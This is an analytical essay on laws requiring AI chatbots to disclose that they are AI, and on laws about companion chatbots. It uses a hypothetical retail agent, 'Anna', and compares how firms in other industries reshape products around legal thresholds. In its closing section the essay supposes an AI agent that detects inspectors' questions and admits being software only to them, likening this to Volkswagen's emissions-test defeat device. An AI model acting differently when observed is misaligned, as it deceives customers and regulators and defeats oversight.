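Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

A provider is, roughly, a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The duty therefore falls on the chain if it built Anna itself, or on the vendor if the chain rents Anna ready-made. In the earlier model, a vendor could choose a convincingly human design while its customers paid the claims. Article 50 gives the vendor its own legal reason to build in the disclosure.

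The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) appeared two weeks before the duty began. The Commission (2026) approved their content in July but put off formal adoption until it had all the translations. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. National authorities enforce the rules, and according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Commission intends the guidelines to shape that enforcement.

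Under the guidelines, the exception applies only where an average person would have "almost no doubt left" that they were dealing with AI. A human profile picture or human-sounding voice makes it less obvious that the system is AI. If the system is open to the public, and its users may include children, elderly people or others less likely to recognize AI, the provider can't rely on the exception at all. The guidelines apply the exception to a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but it would not cover a furniture website's chatbot, even if Anna's photograph were replaced with a cartoon robot.

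One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, although the system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about whether it is. Calling Anna an "assistant" is not sufficient, nor is a line in the terms and conditions or a general statement that the website uses AI.

Under the guidelines, the duty doesn't apply if an employee properly reviews a reply and sends it, because the customer is then dealing with that employee. The duty still applies if an employee could have stepped in but didn't. When a conversation mixes AI and human replies, the provider must disclose which ones come from AI. The weak point is the word "properly", since an employee who approved a reply every two seconds would be doing little more than the person who clicks to launch a call.

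The guidelines exclude scripted agents that give simple automated replies based on fixed rules, because these are not AI under the act. A version of Anna that matched keywords to prewritten answers could probably keep the photograph without having to disclose under Article 50 that it is a bot. EU consumer law would still prohibit misleading customers about the main characteristics of a product or service.

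### Changing Anna one feature at a time

The table shows whether someone must tell the customer that Anna is software. Each row after the first changes one feature of the original design. In the EU column, the duty belongs to the provider. Nebraska is missing because its exclusion for customer service probably applies in every row.

| Version of Anna | SB 1001 | Utah | Maine | AB 1609 | Article 50 |
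|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Only with intent to deceive | Not unless asked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The customer asks, "Are you a bot?" | Only with intent to deceive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed, prewritten replies | Only with intent to deceive | No | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| An employee finishes each chat | Perhaps not | Not unless asked | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the AI's replies |
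| An employee properly reviews and sends every reply | No | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| No photograph, human name or delay, and an obviously robotic style | Probably not | Not unless asked | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

If a company scripts its agent's replies, it has no duty to disclose under Utah's law and probably none under AB 1609 or Article 50, even though the customer sees the same photograph and typing dots. AB 1609 covers only AI that gives "adaptive, human-like responses". The three laws therefore burden companies for making an agent responsive as well as for making it seem human. A company is unlikely to give up a language model to avoid adding one sentence to a chat window, but a company that already uses a scripted agent has less reason to tell customers it is a bot.

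If the chain wants to avoid disclosure, removing the human features helps most in Maine and under AB 1609, where the duty depends on whether people are likely to be misled. It doesn't help in the EU, because the website is open to the public. Under Utah's law, it could make the chain more likely to have to disclose, since more customers might ask whether they're talking to a bot.

### Which way the laws push

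Under a misled-person test, the chain can comply by making Anna obviously mechanical, or by keeping the photograph and stating clearly that Anna is an AI, although the photograph itself may be a risk under AB 1609. Adding the statement is usually cheaper. An obviously mechanical agent also has little commercial advantage over one that discloses, because most customers will realize they are dealing with software either way. If companies expect officials to enforce such a law, most should therefore choose disclosure, and may keep their agents warm, quick and humanlike.

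If companies expect no enforcement, the test hardly matters, and they will disclose only if they think it is good for business. The experiments discussed later measure how much disclosure reduces sales.

In the earlier example, hiding the machine earned the chain an extra 50 cents per conversation. CompliancePoint puts Maine's maximum penalty at $1,000. At that amount, hiding stops being profitable if the chain pays the penalty on more than one conversation in 2,000. Under AB 1609, the penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. At $10,000, the break-even point is one conversation in 20,000.

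These figures assume that every conversation is a separate violation, which AB 1609 doesn't specify. If a court treated the whole deployment of Anna as one violation, the chain would pay at most $5,000 the first time, which it would earn back in 10,000 conversations. For a business with $500 million in revenue, $5,000 is 0.001% of a year's sales.

Utah has a remedy better suited to this problem. Its Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, but it can also ask a court to make the company give up the money it received by breaking the law. That amount grows with the company's sales, so a large deployer can't treat it as a small fixed cost.

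The state disclosure duties are enforced mainly by officials. AB 1609 and Nebraska's law expressly rule out private suits, so a customer can't use either to bring a class action like those under the TCPA. When California's legislature considered SB 1001, its analysts expected the state's justice department to spend only tens of thousands of dollars on investigations and prosecutions. Schwartz took this to mean less than one full-time attorney a year.

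But checking a website is much easier than investigating telephone calls. An official can open the chat window, look for a disclosure, ask Anna whether it is a person, and save the answer. No customer has to notice anything or complain. If Anna claims to be human, the official could open fifty chats at once to see whether they all get a thoughtful reply within seconds, then demand the vendor's contract or the staff schedule.

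## Statutes that burden open-ended conversation

A newer group of laws puts duties on agents that converse freely and build up something like a relationship with the user. Suppose the furniture chain upgrades Anna to remember each customer. When a man comes back in March, the agent asks whether his mother, who was in the hospital in January, likes the armchair he bought her. Even with a notice at the top of the window saying that Anna is an AI, this version could cost more to run than the old one because of these duties.

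Unlike robocall rules, these laws mostly burden adaptive conversation rather than scripts. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 chatbot laws that governors in 15 states had signed by late August, 11 of them in 2026. By November the Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that publishes the tracker, had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for the year.

### Eleven definitions

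*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, February 2026) sorts the definitions in state and federal bills into eleven types. Five define chatbots in general, three companion chatbots, and three mental health chatbots.

The broadest definition, used in bills in Vermont, Arizona and Massachusetts, covers any automated system that simulates conversation. It may include a support bot that offers a menu and follows a decision tree. Other bills cover only systems that use AI, and some only generative AI. The federal GUARD Act and bills in several states are narrower still. They cover a system only if it accepts open-ended input and its replies are not predetermined, so they exclude a bot that sends fixed replies, no matter how human it sounds.

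Some bills define their scope less by how the system works. Hawaii's bill covers chatbots open to the general public but has a long list of exclusions. Bills in Utah and Nebraska would have covered only chatbots with humanlike responses, a likely audience of minors, and at least a million monthly users.

None of the Vermont, Arizona and Massachusetts bills with the broadest definition had passed a legislative chamber by late August. Maine's disclosure law is unusual among the laws that passed because it can apply to prewritten replies.

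Legislators have defined companion chatbots by what the agent can do, what it does, or what its developer meant it to do. California's model requires only that the agent be able to keep up a relationship with a user. New York's requires that the agent remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The original GUARD Act's definition depended on whether the developer had designed the chatbot to encourage emotional interaction.

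Mental health bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana cover systems that talk like a therapist and lead users to reasonably believe they are getting treatment. The bills explicitly exempt systems with scripted output.

### When Anna becomes a companion

The table compares three state laws with the GUARD Act as a Senate committee amended it.

| Law | What makes an agent a companion | Is customer service exempt? | When must the user be told it is AI? |
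|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | It can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Yes, if the agent has only that or similar business uses | If a reasonable person would be misled |
| Washington, HB 2225 | It can sustain a relationship | Only if the agent avoids certain relationship-building behavior | At the start and every three hours |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | It remembers users, raises emotional topics unprompted and keeps up a personal dialogue | Yes, however well the agent converses | If a reasonable person would believe it is human |
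| GUARD Act (proposed) | It simulates a relationship or emotional interaction in specified ways | No, but narrow-purpose agents are | At the start of each conversation |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and can meet a user's social needs, including by having human traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out, the definition does not mention memory or unsolicited questions, so an agent could meet it without either. But the definition excludes a bot "used only for customer service", which probably exempts Anna, even though it asks about the customer's mother.

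Washington copied much of California's definition but left out the phrase "social needs". The phrase reads more naturally as narrowing California's scope than widening it, since an agent must meet this condition as well as the rest of the definition. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) suggests instead that the phrase may widen the scope.

The customer service exemption differs more. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) exempts a customer service bot if it does not maintain a relationship across conversations "and generate outputs that are likely to elicit emotional responses". The word "and" suggests that a bot loses the exemption only if it does both, whereas the same law's exemption for voice assistants uses "or". Anna remembers the customer and asks about his sick mother, so it probably does both, and the chain would have to treat it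 as a companion.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It exempts software that operates solely for customer service "regardless of the software's capability" to converse in natural language. A furniture chain's bot in Oregon can therefore be as conversational as the chain likes, provided that it is used only for customer service. The Oregon and Washington laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

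The operator of an agent that counts as a companion has duties beyond displaying a notice in the chat window. In all three states, the operator must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must publish its details. California and Oregon also require annual reports on how often the agent referred users to a crisis service. Each state adds duties toward minors. Washington, for example, prohibits techniques that prolong a child's emotional relationship with the agent, such as excessive praise or simulated loneliness when the child tries to leave.

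Much of this cost is the same for a company with a thousand users as for one with a million. Suppose that writing and updating the protocol costs the chain $60,000 a year, and that Anna's memory earns an extra two cents per chat. The memory then covers the cost of the protocol only above three million chats a year. A retailer with fewer chats would do better to remove the memory, while a company that sells only companionship would pay for the protocol.

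Lawsuits add a less predictable cost. In California and Oregon, an injured user can recover actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That is twice the TCPA's basic award, but these users have to show that the violation injured them. Because their injuries differ, their claims will be harder to combine into a class action than claims over identical calls. In Washington, a violation counts as an unfair practice under the state's general consumer protection act.

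### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley and a bipartisan group introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The bill went to the full Senate in May. The Senate had not voted on it by late June and does not appear to have done so since. The bill will die if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

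It is also one of several competing proposals. The House has passed its own package of child safety bills, including chatbot rules. In August a Senate committee advanced four other proposals, setting up a conflict with the House package, which several senators call "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

The US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) defines an AI chatbot as a service that accepts open-ended input and "generates responses that are not fully predetermined". It excludes services that cannot respond on topics outside a narrow purpose and whose replies are "limited to contextualized replies", a phrase it does not define. It defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by showing persistent affection, engaging with the user's emotional disclosures, or presenting a lasting persona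 as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

The committee's amendments made a company's compliance costs depend more on whether it designs its chatbot as a companion. The original bill would have required companies to verify the age of everyone who used any AI chatbot and to remind users every 30 minutes that it was not human. Under the amended text before the US Senate, age checks apply only to companions, and companies may not let minors use them. Other chatbots need only disclose at the start that they are AI, avoid claiming to be human, and make clear at intervals that they don't provide professional services. The amendments also raised the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation.

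So an agent that only responds would face modest duties, while one that encourages users to confide in it would lose every customer under 18 and need proof of age from the rest. A furniture chain would probably stop Anna from asking about shoppers' mothers rather than check their identification. It could also restrict Anna to discussing furniture, which might take the agent outside the definition of a chatbot.

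The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that the definitions could reach customer service tools and summaries in search results. The amended definition of a companion is more specific than the one EFF criticized, but the definition of a chatbot still depends on whether replies are unscripted. A support agent built on a general language model can discuss almost anything unless its deployer prevents it, so many support agents would not qualify for the narrow-purpose exclusion without changes. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes the bill as close to a ban on chatbots for children. It argues that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. If that is right, a company that makes its agent colder to avoid being covered by the bill takes something useful away from minors.

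### China's rules

China already has a similar distinction in force. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published interim measures on humanlike AI services on April 10, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures apply to public AI services that simulate human personality traits and provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). They took effect on July 15 and make providers liable for violations (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

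According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, China's final measures exclude customer service bots and productivity tools, and are narrower than a draft from December 2025. If so, Chinese regulators, like most American legislators, have imposed duties on emotional companions and few or none on sales agents.

### Ways out

A company can escape these laws by changing what its agent does or by changing how it describes the agent. Changing only the description is creative compliance. A change in behavior may be deterrence working as intended, because Washington's legislature was worried about chatbots that imitate "empathy, affection, or intimacy", and a company that stops its agent from doing so has done what the legislature wanted.

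| Change | Where it could help | Is the agent less humanlike? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe it as customer service | California, Oregon | No |
| Put it inside another service | Five state bills, as they stood in March 2026 | No |
| Restrict it to one topic | GUARD Act | Somewhat |
| Delete its memory between sessions | California, Washington, Oregon | Yes, to returning users |
| Remove emotional questions and affection | Washington, Oregon, GUARD Act's companion rules | Yes |
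| Use only prewritten replies | California, Washington, GUARD Act | Usually |

The easiest way for a deployer to avoid these statutes is to label its agent as customer service. It can call the agent a "shopping assistant" in the contract and on the website without changing the software. How well this works depends on the words "only" and "solely" in the statutes, because people also ask support bots about unrelated things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) notes that many bills don't say whether a system's primary purpose determines if it is covered. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, warned that plaintiffs might sue over any bot that has human traits or sustains a relationship, especially if its work is not strictly customer service. It advised companies to review their chatbots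 for "companion" features, which may lead them to change the product as well as the label.

Lawyers disagree about how much protection the label gives, even in Oregon. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546 the first chatbot law with real teeth* suggests that the law could apply to a retailer whose support portal follows up on recent purchases. The exemption seems to cover a portal that does only that. A retailer that could not rely on the exemption would have to know what counts as an emotional topic, which the law doesn't define. LexBlog asks whether applying for a loan or shopping for clothes would qualify.

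Other bills let a company avoid duties by placing its agent inside another service. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes six state bills modeled on Oregon's. Five of them exempted chatbots housed within another service, which critics said could benefit Google and Meta. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. The bills in Hawaii, Idaho, Colorado and Georgia have since become law, and Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill. Legislators may have changed the exemptions before the final votes. With such an exemption, a company could shed its duties by moving a character from its own app into a messaging service, even if users noticed no difference in the conversation.

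The US House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a bill from June, would cover only AI with "the primary purpose of simulating human conversation and interaction". A company could argue that its agent's primary purpose is tutoring or shopping and that conversation is only a means to that end.

Limits on topics are harder to fake, because anyone can test them by asking about something else. All three state laws exempt video game characters that talk only about the game. A blacksmith in a fantasy game may discuss swords charmingly, but the company loses the exemption if the character can also console a player whose parents are divorcing. A blacksmith who stays on topic may still seem quite human, since real shopkeepers also steer conversations back to what they sell.

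Deleting memory has a larger effect on returning users. Under Oregon's definition, an agent that never retains information from earlier sessions lacks one of the three required behaviors. The California and Washington definitions require that the agent be *able* to sustain a relationship, which is hard to do with someone it has forgotten. Under this wording, merely turning memory off may not be enough to avoid the definition, as with the TCPA's "capacity" test for dialing equipment.

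Prewritten replies usually make an agent stiffer, but they can still express emotion. A bot that sends every user "I missed you today" at eight each morning, without adapting to anyone, would probably fall outside California's definition. Oregon's definition may be broader, because it also includes "algorithms that recognize emotion from input". A bot that detects that a user is sad and picks one of twenty fixed consolations might therefore be covered in Oregon, if it also shows the three required behaviors.

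### Character.AI's stories

The clearest product change on record came from Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters and imitations of famous ones. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. It kept open-ended chat for adults and then offered teenagers Stories, a structured format in which the user picks characters and a genre and chooses what happens next in an AI-generated plot.

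This change made the product less humanlike for teenagers, because a user who only chooses between two doors in a haunted house has no character to confide in. It also brought the product closer to the GUARD Act's exemption, since a story that lets users pick only from set options does not accept open-ended input.

But no statute required the change. California's governor had signed SB 243 sixteen days before the announcement, and the law would not take effect until January. For users known to be minors, it requires disclosure, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and reasonable measures against sexual content. The company could have met these duties and kept the chat. It also changed the product for minors everywhere, though it could have started with California if it wanted only to comply with that state's law.

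The GUARD Act came closer to what Character.AI did, because it would have banned companions for minors. Senators introduced it one day before the company's announcement. A company can't plan such a change in a day, but Character.AI may have expected the bill. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that some AI companies were tightening their rules, possibly to ward off federal regulation.

Lawsuits probably mattered more. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead. By early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum had counted 13 cases over chatbots, most brought by parents whose children had harmed themselves or tried to. These suits rest largely on general claims, such as product defects or negligence, so a company gains little by falling just outside a statutory definition. It has to reduce the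 harm, or at least the chance that a jury will blame it.

Publicity can't be separated cleanly from the lawsuits, because reporters covered the suits and legislators cited the same deaths. In its announcement, Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat affects teenagers. A company defending itself in court has reasons to present its motives that way. The order of events still suggests that liability and bad publicity were the main causes, and that the prospect of legislation added to them.

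Meta announced a similar change in January 2026. It said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, but keep its general assistant available to them. The announcement came shortly before a trial in New Mexico over children's safety on its platforms, so here too a lawsuit explains the change at least as well as any chatbot statute does. In 2025, after a family blamed ChatGPT for their son's suicide, OpenAI instead added safety features for teenagers and left open-ended conversation in place.

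These products all served teenagers who might turn to software for company or comfort. No comparable redesign of a sales or support agent seems to be public. Most of the new laws exempt those agents, so their deployers have had less reason to change them.

### Less like a friend, still taken for a person

The companion laws penalize traits that make software seem human over weeks, such as remembering a user's troubles and asking about them later. Software needs much less than this to pass as human in a single conversation. If the chain deletes Anna's memory, stops the questions about relatives and restricts Anna to discussing furniture, the chain escapes most of the companion duties. Anna could still fool a first-time customer with its photograph and typing dots, because a human shop assistant would also stick to furniture and know nothing about a stranger's mother. Only the disclosure laws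 would restrict this. Many users of companion apps, by contrast, know that they are talking to software and become attached to it anyway.

Still, these laws are strong evidence against any general claim that liability rules favor AI agents that seem human. Where they apply, a company saves money by scripting its agent, limiting it to a narrow subject or making its manner colder. The laws don't reduce a company's duties when users mistake its AI companion for a person, and in California and Oregon the company must then also disclose that the companion is an AI.

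Washington and Oregon will soon provide a better test of how strongly this pressure affects ordinary businesses. Their laws take effect on the same day, but only Washington makes the customer service exemption depend on how the agent behaves. If retailers remove memory and personal questions for customers in Seattle but keep them for customers in Portland, the cause is much more likely to be the statute than lawsuits or publicity, which reach both cities.

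## Measured responses: how firms in other industries reshape products around legal thresholds

Carmakers and drinks companies have worked around legal thresholds for years. Their products come with published figures, such as weight, fuel economy or sugar content, which researchers have used to measure how much companies change a product to stay on the cheaper side of a threshold.

### How researchers detect a response

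A notch is a legal threshold at which a small change in a product causes a jump in tax, duty or liability. Suppose a government charges 20 cents on every chocolate bar that weighs 50 grams or more. A company that sells a 50-gram bar can avoid the charge by making it one gram lighter. If many companies do this, shops will stock unusually many 49-gram bars and unusually few slightly heavier ones. Economists call this crowding "bunching".

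To measure it, researchers estimate how many products each weight would have had without the charge. They usually fit a smooth curve to the product counts at weights away from the line and extend it across the affected weights. In this invented market, the curve predicts 40 products at every weight.

| Weight (grams) | Products on sale | Products expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
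| 49 | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| 51 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 52 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| 53 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

There are 60 more 49-gram bars than expected, and 60 fewer bars at the next three weights up. If the missing bars were shrunk to 49 grams, they lost an average of about 1.7 grams each, or 3% of their chocolate. The companies pay nothing on the smaller bars, and their customers eat almost as much chocolate as before.

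A peak next to a legal threshold can have causes other than the law. Companies like round numbers, so a peak at 100-gram bars may have nothing to do with tax. The best test is whether the peak moves when the threshold does. If the government lowers the threshold to 45 grams and the peak moves to 44, the tax is almost certainly responsible. Even then, we can't infer anyone's motives from the peak, because selection pressure could also produce it without anyone intending it.

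### A tenth of a mile per gallon

The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a new car's fuel economy gets worse. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or better, $1,000 for one rated just below that, and $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Improving a car's rating from 22.4 to 22.5 therefore saves $1,000 in tax on every car sold, but only about 2.4 gallons of fuel a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles.

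Fuel-economy labels create a similar threshold because they show whole numbers. A car rated at 22.5 mpg is labeled 23, while one rated at 22.4 is labeled 22. This rounding doesn't affect any tax, but the higher number looks better in a showroom.

If carmakers ignored these thresholds, ratings ending in .5 should be about as common as ratings ending in .4. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers responded to both the tax and the labels by adjusting ratings just enough for cars to qualify for better treatment. Canada has also used rebates and levies that changed in steps with a car's fuel consumption, giving carmakers the same kind of incentive.

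A car that tests slightly better should also burn slightly less fuel on the road, so these changes were real improvements. But an extra tenth of a mile per gallon cut the tax by $1,000 at a threshold and by nothing elsewhere, so the tax rewarded carmakers for improving the cars nearest the thresholds, whether or not those cars could save the most fuel.

### Heavier cars and easier targets

Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars. Under the standard for cars sold from 2001 to 2008, the target fell from 13 to 10.5 kilometers per liter once a car weighed 1,520 kilograms. A company with a 1,450-kilogram car could move closer to compliance by improving the engine or by adding 70 kilograms.

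Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined every new vehicle configuration sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 a year. They sorted the configurations into bands 10 kilograms wide and fitted this curve to the count in each band:

cⱼ = β₀ + β₁wⱼ + β₂wⱼ² + … + β₇wⱼ⁷ + (extra cars at a notch) + error

Here cⱼ is the number of configurations in band j, and wⱼ is their weight. The terms with w describe a smooth curve, and the next term accounts for any pile-up at a threshold so that the pile-up doesn't distort the curve. The first version of the curve is too low because the cars that moved to a notch left gaps at lower weights. Ito and Sallee therefore raised the curve below each notch until it accounted for the right total number of cars, and recalculated until the estimate stopped changing.

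At 1,520 kilograms they found 285 more configurations than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number. The affected cars had gained an average of 115 kilograms. Across the market, companies had made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms, to reach an easier target. These figures are probably low, because the method assumes that no car moved up by more than one step.

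In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with different weight thresholds, and the peaks moved to the new thresholds. It also began paying buyers about $1,000 for models that met the new targets early, so the later peaks could reflect either the standard or the payments, whereas the earlier peaks reflect only the standard.

The extra weight worked against the law's purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimated that the added weight would cause about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's five million new cars.

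Weight-based targets keep makers of large cars from facing much higher costs than makers of small ones. But in Ito and Sallee's simulations, a single target for all cars evened out those costs better if companies could trade credits for exceeding it, and it gave them no reason to add weight.

### Sugar just below the line

In March 2016 the British government announced a levy on soft drinks with added sugar, to start in April 2018. Manufacturers would owe 18 pence a liter on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters, 24 pence on drinks with 8 grams or more, and nothing on drinks with less than 5. The government wanted companies to change their recipes and gave them two years to do it.

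Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, collected 209,637 observations of drinks on supermarket websites between September 2015 and February 2019. They projected the trend from before the announcement forward and compared it with what happened. Before the announcement, 52% of the drinks that the levy could affect were above the 5-gram line. By February 2019 only 15% were, which was 33.8 percentage points below the projected trend. Among fruit juices and milk drinks, which were exempt, the share above the line was only 7.9 points below its projected trend.

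Most of this change happened before companies owed any tax. Fifty days before the levy began, the share of drinks above the sugar threshold was already 19.5 percentage points below the trend. Many manufacturers cut sugar to just below the threshold, and the researchers found a new peak in the number of drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams per 100 milliliters. Even so, average sugar content fell by 2.13 grams per 100 milliliters, or 38%.

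The study counted products rather than sales, so a drink that nobody bought had the same weight as Coca-Cola. *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Brogaard and Vyas, 2026) used household purchases instead.

| Sugar per 100 ml | Share of liters bought before the levy | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4.5 g | 62% | 74% |
| 4.5–5 g | 2% | 10% |
| 5–8 g | 8% | 5% |
| Over 8 g | 28% | 12% |

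The share of drinks just under the levy's sugar threshold rose fivefold, but the share well below it rose by more percentage points, partly because people switched to diet drinks. Nearly 80% of the fall in sugar intake came from manufacturers changing their recipes. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, a follow-up at one large supermarket, found that the share of drinks below the threshold was still rising gradually in March 2020.

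Companies still had little reason to go further once a drink was just under the threshold. *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, points out that cutting more sugar at that stage saves no tax. The government had proposed lowering the threshold to 4 grams but settled on 4.5, starting in January 2028. The Grocer, a trade magazine, checked 1,855 products and found 365 between 4 and 4.5 grams, including Pepsi and Fanta, that will avoid the tax because of this change.

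Brogaard and Vyas estimate that the 2028 changes, which also extend the levy to milk-based drinks, will reduce sugar from soft drinks by about 2.1% if no company changes its recipes, but by only 1.1% if companies reformulate 65% of the affected products. A drink that goes from 4.6 grams to just under the 4.5-gram threshold loses hardly any sugar, and it avoids a price rise that would have led some people to buy a diet drink instead.

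### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer comparison with AI agents because it applies to automated decisions. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain software for hiring or promotion to have it independently audited for bias each year, publish the results, and notify applicants.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

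The law applies if an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. It probably stops applying if the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for the work sample, and never lets the score overrule a person. The software would be the same, and many of the same people would be hired.

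*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to find out how many employers were complying. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have sent notices privately, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them. They call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the companies that comply but not the ones that break the law. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere.

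Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. US regulators often see a warning sign of discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit such a result, but a published audit could help someone sue under a different law. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below four-fifths. In a companion study, auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

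A published audit can also hide problems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors combine data from different positions and employers. A tool that disadvantages women applying for warehouse jobs could then look fair because of its results for office jobs.

The city has done little to challenge employers' decisions about whether the law covers them. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies. These were only possible violations,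 but the gap suggests the city was missing problems it could have found from public information.

### Token human review in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets a similar threshold. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A bank whose software rejects loan applications might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each rejection.

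If the employee has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, each one gets 72 seconds. An employee who sees only the score and always follows it adds nothing to the decision. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data-protection authorities wrote that a company cannot avoid the restriction by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

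In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a different way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. Someone who was refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that it merely supplied information, while lenders made the decisions.

The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that applicants might otherwise get no explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't give one and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

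This test is harder to avoid than New York's because it depends on what lenders do with the score. If a bank rejects 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, a written policy saying that its staff consider many factors won't help much. The court did not say how often staff would have to depart from the score, so a bank could still try overturning a few more rejections.

### What makes a change real

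| Rule | What it measures | Is that the harm? | Cost of a small change | Who can check | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Guzzler Tax | Fuel economy | Nearly | Low near a line | Regulators, with a standard test | Small improvements |
| Japanese fuel targets | Weight, to set the target | No | Moderate | Anyone with a scale | Heavier cars |
| UK drinks levy | Sugar content | Yes | Moderate | Anyone who can test a drink | Large sugar cuts, many ending just below the line |
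| Local Law 144 | The score's role in a decision | No | Very low | Mostly the employer | Few published audits |

The most important factor is whether the law measures the harm itself. A company that cuts sugar to avoid the drinks levy reduces the harm even if it cares only about the tax. Japanese regulators could check a car's weight easily and accurately, but this didn't help because the law rewarded the wrong feature.

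Companies respond faster when the change is easy to make, whether or not the response serves the law's purpose. The drinks levy worked partly because manufacturers could replace sugar with sweeteners and keep selling the same brands. Local Law 144 is weak partly because an employer can change a score's official weight in an afternoon. In click-to-dial systems, adding a mouse click was also easier than having a person conduct the whole call.

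Outside checks matter most when the measured feature is hidden. A job applicant cannot see how much weight an employer gave to a score, whereas a supermarket can send a bottle to a laboratory. Tests also have to resemble ordinary use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. An AI agent that recognized an inspector's questions could likewise tell inspectors that it was software without telling customers.

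### Applying the tests to conversation

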